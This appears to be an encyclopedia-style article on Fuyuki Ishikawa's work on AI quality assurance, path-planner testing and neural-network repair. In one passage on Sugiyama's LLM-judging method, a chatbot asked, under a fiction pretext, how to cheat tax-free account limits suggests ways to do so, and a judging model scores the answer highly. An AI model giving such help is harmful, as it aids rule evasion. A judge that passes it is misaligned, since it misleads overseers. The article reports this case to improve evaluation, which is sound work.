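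Other measures lose their meaning. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program, and code with a high number may be hard to maintain. A neural network has only one such path, so its score is always the same, however erratically it behaves. Kuwajima and Ishikawa would look at its size and robustness instead. SQuaRE also has a measure for the time a modification takes, but engineers generally can't predict how long a model will take to retrain. They also can't measure how much a model depends on the components around it, which matters if a company wants to replace one of them.

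Kuwajima and Ishikawa then compared SQuaRE with the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. They proposed extending SQuaRE to cover risks to human autonomy, risks from unfair bias, and privacy, whose absence surprised them. They also wanted to widen "usability" into "collaboratability", which includes whether people can control and understand a system that acts on its own. They left out some of the guidelines' items, such as effects on democracy, because they were concerned with evaluating a system rather than its wider social impact.

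The paper won the industry track's best-paper award at ISSRE 2019, a conference on software reliability. It is a conceptual analysis without a trial on a real product, and several of its proposals name properties that engineers still need a way to measure. But its direction was sound. ISO/IEC (2024) later issued TS 25058, guidance on evaluating AI systems that covers transparency, people's ability to intervene, and societal and ethical risks. Many people wanted these issues addressed by then, so the similarity isn't evidence that the paper influenced the guidance.

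### The QA4AI guideline

QA4AI published its guideline for developers in May 2019. It has five parts, each with a checklist:

- **Data integrity:** whether there is enough suitable data, whether the company may legally use it, and whether the test data are independent of the training data.
- **Model robustness:** whether the model is accurate, copes with new and varied inputs, and avoids getting worse after an update or going out of date.
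- **System quality:** whether the whole product is useful, and whether it can prevent accidents or limit the harm from them.
- **Process agility:** how quickly the team can collect data, find the cause of a problem, recover from it and release an improvement.
- **Customer expectation:** how much customers expect, and how well they understand the technology.

QA4AI advises developers to balance the five parts, as Matsu explains in *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (2022). A highly accurate model isn't enough if the team needs months to correct a fault, or if the customer expects it never to be wrong. The fifth part, customer expectations, is unusual for a document on software quality, but it follows from the contract problem Ishikawa described in 2018. A developer who can't promise a specific level of accuracy has to discuss with the customer what the product will get wrong.

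The guideline also applies these ideas to five kinds of product. One is the voice interface, such as a smart speaker, and Matsu gives an example of a five-level scale for it. At level 1, the system performs the wrong function, such as telling a fortune when the user asks for music. At level 2, it chooses the right function but the wrong action, such as skipping to the next song when the user says stop. At level 3, it plays the wrong singer. At level 4, it plays songs that hardly suit summer when the user asks for summer songs, and at level 5 it does what the user meant. Customers in this example take it for granted that a product avoids the first three levels, though what is acceptable depends on the product. The scale lets testers record how bad a mistake is even when a request has no single right answer.

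Ishikawa and ten co-authors presented the QA4AI guideline at the SEKE conference in 2020, where it took second place in the best-paper awards. It also won a prize for practical work from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The research institute AIST and NII had set up a committee that produced a separate guideline on machine learning quality management, whose fourth edition came out in December 2023. The AIST guideline works down from the quality users experience to the properties of the data and model that produce it. It explains more clearly why each property matters, but a developer can probably start using QA4AI's sooner because it relies more on checklists and worked cases.

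QA4AI later extended its guideline to large language models. The latest known edition dates from April 2025. *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), by the quality team at SmartHR, lists it as a reference for testing products that use such models. The guideline's criteria include how well a model answers and whether its answers are ethical.

Asei Sugiyama of the company Citadel AI objects in *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a collection of cases from the AI Quality Management Initiative (AIQMI), that criteria such as ethics are extremely hard to quantify. People working on AI quality in companies formed the initiative to help one another, according to AIQMI's *AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブの設立について* (2024). Sugiyama adds that good behaviour depends on the product. A fortune-telling chatbot should listen and give vague answers, which would be a fault in most other chatbots. Even experts can't fully state their criteria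 in advance, because they change their minds as they judge examples.

Sugiyama's remedy is to have experts judge a few hundred answers and write down their reasons as they go. A second language model then uses these notes to judge further answers, and the team checks its judgements against the experts'. In his example, a user asks an investment chatbot for ways to cheat the limits on a tax-free account, supposedly for a comic, and the chatbot suggests some. The judging model gave this answer full marks when it had only a general instruction to judge relevance. Sugiyama then added the rules of the account and a warning against suggesting forbidden practices, even in fiction, and the score fell to zero. The example shows that general criteria can miss a serious fault. It is weak evidence that the method would catch an unfamiliar fault, because the warning described almost exactly this one.

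QA4AI doesn't appear to have replied. It could answer that a checklist can be useful without producing a score, because it reminds a team to ask about ethics before deciding how to judge it. QA4AI also already adapts its criteria to the product, as in the voice-interface scale. Sugiyama's method could supply the detail that a general guideline lacks, if people keep checking the second model's judgements, as Ishikawa urged in his 2024 research introduction.

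## Testing and repairing AI systems

### ERATO MMSD and a path planner from Mazda

From October 2016 to March 2022, Ishikawa worked on ERATO MMSD, Ichiro Hasuo's project to extend formal methods from software to physical systems. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded the project, and its main application was automated driving. Ishikawa was a co-principal investigator, and his group focused on testing and debugging. Much of the group's work used a prototype path planner from Mazda, according to NII's *Automated Technique to Efficiently Discover Severe Problems in Automated Driving Systems* (2021). NII adds that the prototype's quality is unrelated to that of the cars Mazda sells.

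A path planner decides where a car should go in the next few seconds. Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, explain how the industrial one works. At each time step it lists many short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead. It then gives each path a cost and takes the cheapest. Six weights, w₁ to w₆, control the cost:

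- w₁ multiplies the path's largest sideways acceleration.
- w₂ is a penalty if that acceleration is over a threshold.
- w₃ is a penalty for speeding.
- w₄ and w₅ are penalties for accelerating and braking too hard.
- w₆ is a penalty for curving too sharply.

As an invented example, suppose w₁ = 2, w₂ = 10 and w₅ = 12. Swerving round a parked van with a sideways acceleration of 3, which is over the threshold, has a penalty of 2 × 3 + 10 = 16. Braking hard in a straight line has a penalty of 12, so the car brakes. If an engineer lowers w₂ to 4, the penalty for swerving falls to 10 and the car swerves.

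Some of these weights may never affect the car's path in a given set of tests. To check for this, Laurent and colleagues multiplied one weight at a time by factors from 0 to 10 and reran the tests. If the path never changes, the tests haven't exercised that weight. In their preliminary experiments, complicated scenarios exercised more of the weights than simple ones did. The check can reveal gaps in the tests, but not whether a weight has a good value.

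### Searching for avoidable collisions

A simulator can run the planner through far more situations than anyone could test by driving, but a simulated crash isn't always the planner's fault. If another car pulls out two metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the gap closes in about 0.14 seconds, and no planner could prevent the crash. An expert would normally have to study each collision to decide whether the planner should have avoided it.

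In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and colleagues replaced this judgement with a definition that needs no knowledge of driving. A collision in scenario s with weights w is avoidable if the same planner can get through s without a collision using different weights, w′.

They looked for such cases with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search Ishikawa had earlier used to choose web services. Each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights. The program simulates the scenario twice, once with the original weights and once with the alternative ones. Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, give the two objectives that guide the search:

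maximise: danger(s, w) − danger(s, w′)

minimise: the difference between w and w′

The first objective favours scenarios that are dangerous for the original planner and safe for the changed one. The second favours small changes to the weights, which are probably easier for an engineer to interpret and less likely to disrupt the rest of the car's driving.

The usual practice in industry was to find a collision first and then look for weights that prevent it. On the industrial planner, searching for collisions and weights at the same time found more avoidable collisions than this two-stage search, which in some cases found none. Calò and colleagues explain that the first stage may select collisions so severe that no choice of weights can prevent them.

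The definition is more useful for showing that a collision was avoidable than for showing that it wasn't. A search that finds no alternative weights may have missed them, and a differently designed planner might have prevented the collision. Weights that prevent one collision may also fail to prevent others, so in a second study in 2020, Calò and colleagues searched at the same time for several collisions and for one set of weights that would prevent them all. Kun Liu, Ishikawa and others instead took the view that no single setting is best everywhere, and let the planner change its weights as its surroundings changed. This makes the planner more flexible but presumably gives testers more behaviour to check.

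Failures other than crashes also matter. In 2021 Yixing Luo, Ishikawa and others searched for severe combinations of problems, such as high acceleration together with sharp steering. Some problems hardly ever occur in a given situation. For example, an overtaking car is unlikely to have too much sideways acceleration. As it searches, their program therefore lowers the priority of problems it has failed to find and raises the priority of severe problems close to those it has already found. On Mazda's planner, this found severe problems more efficiently, although such a program could stop looking for a problem that is rare but possible.

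A failing scenario may also contain many cars and obstacles that had nothing to do with the failure. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) describe how to reduce it to the smallest scenario that still fails in the same way, so engineers can see the cause more easily.

### Engineerable AI

A planner can avoid a pedestrian only if the car has recognised one. Recognition usually depends on a deep neural network (DNN), a model with many layers of numerical weights set during training. Ishikawa said in 2021 that the work would extend from planning to recognition through "Engineerable AI" (eAI), the JST project he led.

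researchmap lists the grant as running from April 2020 to March 2025. According to JST's first annual report on the full project, *令和2年度 研究開発年次報告書*, which covers January to March 2021, an exploratory stage ran until December 2020 and full-scale research began the next month. The researchmap dates presumably cover both stages.

Ishikawa explained the project's aims in a December 2023 talk, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*. An average such as "at least 85% correct" isn't enough to make a system safe. A hospital may need a system to detect a rare condition, and a carmaker may want to reduce several especially dangerous kinds of error. Engineers often lacked the data to do the first and enough control over training to do the second. Ishikawa contrasted eAI, which was meant to give engineers ways to act on a bad result, with explainable AI, which might show a doctor the part of an image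 that led to a cancer diagnosis.

The full project began with groups at NII, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Osaka, Kyushu and Waseda universities. A later summary, JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, omits Osaka and adds Hokkaido University, Keio University and the National Cancer Center. Fujitsu also worked with NII and Kyushu on tools for repairing networks. Hironori Washizaki's group at Waseda worked on a framework that links a product's requirements and risks to building, repairing and monitoring the model.

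Kenji Suzuki's group in Tokyo led the medical work. Its networks learn how close an image is to a model image of a condition, instead of only learning to label each case. Ishikawa reported that this gave reliable diagnoses with about 100 training cases, and that adding knowledge such as the shape of a lesion made them more reliable. He said that conventional methods need at least 100,000 examples, but the number depends heavily on the task, so comparing the two figures doesn't directly measure how much data the approach saves.

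### Repair without new errors

Ishikawa's own group worked mainly on repair. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and an engineer makes a change that fixes 250 errors but breaks 150 correct answers. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. But if the fixed errors were vans mistaken for cars, and the new ones include missed pedestrians, the product is now more dangerous. Even if the new errors are harmless, someone has to check all 150 to find that out.

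The usual way to fix a neural network is to retrain it. This can change every weight, so it commonly introduces new errors, which engineers call regressions. An earlier method, Arachne, changes only some weights, but it chooses them by their effect on the errors and ignores their effect on correct answers. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to choose the weights more carefully in *NeuRecover*. Ishikawa was the only one of the seven authors from outside Fujitsu.

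NeuRecover uses the history of the network's training. It compares the network after its last epoch (one pass through the training data) with a saved copy from the epoch before. The network now misclassifies some images that it used to get right ("regressed") and correctly classifies others that it used to get wrong ("improved"). A weight is a good candidate for repair if it changed a lot in the last epoch and strongly affects the regressed images but not the improved ones.

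The program measures a weight's effect on an image in two ways. The backward effect, ∂L/∂w, is how quickly the network's error L changes as the weight w changes. The forward effect, o × w, is the signal that the weight passes on when it receives the signal o. The program ranks the weights on each measure, keeps the top ones and selects:

(B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

B and F are the sets of weights with the largest backward and forward effects on the regressed or improved images, and W_diff is the set that changed most. The symbol ∩ keeps the weights in every set, and \ removes those that matter for the improved images.

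Next, a method called particle swarm optimisation looks for better values for the selected weights. It starts with 200 candidate settings and adjusts them for up to 100 rounds. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best setting it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found, with some randomness. The score for a setting is:

(P + 1) / (L_wrong + 1) + α × (K + 1) / (L_right + 1)

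P is the share of misclassified images that the setting fixes, and K is the share of a sample of correctly classified images that stay correct. The sample consists of the correctly classified images with the largest error, since these are the closest to going wrong. L_wrong and L_right are the network's errors on the two groups. A larger α puts more emphasis on avoiding regressions.

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover with three kinds of network on pictures of traffic signs, everyday objects and animals, and clothes. In one test they tried to stop a network from mistaking cats for dogs:

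| Method | Errors on cats fixed | Correct answers broken, all classes | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 points |

The network had about 340 errors on cats and 8,090 correct answers in all. NeuRecover fixed about 16 cat errors and broke about 40 correct answers, while retraining fixed about 59 and broke about 400. Both also fixed errors in other classes, so overall accuracy rose.

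NeuRecover is clearly the most cautious of the three, but it fixes few of the errors it targets. With two of the three networks for clothes, it fixed only about 2% of them. Tokui and colleagues accept that retraining is better when any improvement is welcome and some regressions are acceptable. They recommend NeuRecover when each new failure takes a lot of work to check. Practitioners from more than ten companies told them of a need for repairs that target specific errors. Failing to recognise a stop sign, for instance, is worse than most other errors.

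The training history may also contribute less than the paper's title suggests, since much of the benefit seems to come from the new scoring formula. Removing the step that protects improved images raised the share of broken answers in seven of nine comparisons, in one case from 1.3% to 2.2%. Going back to Arachne's scoring formula raised it in eight of nine, and in that same case to 14.2%.

Tokui and colleagues note that they tried only one optimisation method and a few image-classification networks and datasets. NeuRecover also changed only the fully connected layers, not the convolutional layers that image-recognition networks rely on heavily.

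### Ranking errors by risk

Engineers working on AI for driving usually have to reduce several kinds of error at once. A repair for one may undo a repair for another, especially if both change the same weights. Davide Li Calsi, Ishikawa and others developed DistRep to address this problem. It finds the weights behind each kind of error, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a motorcyclist or a train for a bus, and searches for a separate repair for each. It then merges the repairs according to how dangerous each error is.

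In March 2023, NII, Kyushu University and JST jointly reported a test of DistRep on a prototype safety benchmark, which a working group had drawn up with people from car companies. The benchmark sorts 12 kinds of misrecognition into three levels of risk and combines them into a total risk score. DistRep lowered the total risk in a setting where existing methods had trouble making the intended repairs at all. The score reflects carmakers' concerns better than average accuracy does, but the result depends on how the working group ranked the errors. The test covered only recognition, while a car's safety also depends on its planner, brakes and other sensors.

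Ishikawa likewise said in the announcement that his team would combine repair with techniques that compensate for the recognition system's weaknesses, and would work on an argument for the safety of the whole vehicle. He compared repair with debugging ordinary software, where fixing faults without causing regressions had always been among the most troublesome and expensive tasks. In his view, developers of AI for high-risk uses can't avoid the same work. By then the partners had also tried regression control outside driving, in a Fujitsu-led experiment on AI for public security in autumn 2022.

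Two papers from 2025 extended repair research beyond classifying single images. *SpectAcle*, by Deyun Lyu, Ishikawa and others, is about finding faults in a neural network that controls a physical system. A controller makes a long series of decisions, and a crash may result from one made well before it, so the method examines sequences of the network's outputs. *Filter-based Repair of Semantic Segmentation in Safety-Critical Systems*, by Sebastian Schneider, Ishikawa and others, deals with networks that assign a class to every pixel. Such a network can get most of a street scene right and still miss part of a pedestrian. Ishikawa's site lists both papers among the key ones in this line of research, and lists eAI and ERATO MMSD as completed.

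Related papers apply repair to other goals. *FairFLRep* (2025), for example, is about finding and repairing the parts of a network that make it unfair. Ishikawa has also continued to test systems that move. His 2024 paper with Thomas Laurent, Paolo Arcaini and Xiao-Yi Zhang applies metamorphic testing to a program that schedules delivery robots.

### Language models and recent work

Ishikawa and Hasuo edited *Safety Assurance under Uncertainties*, which came out in May 2025, three years after ERATO MMSD ended. Ishikawa's chapters, as listed by the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab, cover formal modelling, search-based engineering, testing under uncertainty, testing machine learning systems, locating faults, and safety standards for automated driving. The range is wide because the methods serve different purposes. For example, a search can find a dangerous scenario but, unlike a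 proof, can't show that there are no others.

Ishikawa continued to speak publicly about autonomous driving after eAI. On 22 September 2025 he gave a talk, *Safety Engineering for Data-Driven AI in Autonomous Driving Systems*, at a JST symposium on automated driving and trust. Two months later, he co-organised the Shonan Meeting on trustworthy foundation models.

By 2024, Ishikawa's research included language models. NII's KAKEN database lists him as a member of a project on quality assurance for large language models, funded for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo leads the project; he previously led Kyushu University's group in eAI. Ishikawa has also used evolutionary search to improve prompts for such models. *SCAPE* (2024), written with Soo Ling Lim and Peter Bentley, applies this method to prompts for conceptual architecture.

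Ishikawa doesn't accept that developers can fulfill their responsibility by having one AI system check another, though these models make that tempting. In his research introduction for NII, updated in November 2024, he adds that no AI will meet every need, so developers have to find the right combination of AI, established software engineering and human work.

This doesn't rule out automated checking, which much of his own research depends on. The collision search, for example, uses one algorithm to find faults in another, but it produces a scenario that an engineer can replay, along with weights that prevent the crash. A language model's opinion that an answer is safe is harder to check, because the model may give a plausible reason for a wrong judgement.

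Ishikawa has also taken up software for quantum computers. A 2025 paper with Masaomi Yamaguchi and Nobukazu Yoshioka adapts "design by contract" to quantum applications. This method uses preconditions and postconditions much as VDM does. Researchmap lists two papers for 2026, one for a conference on human-robot interaction in March and one for a workshop on quantum software engineering in April.
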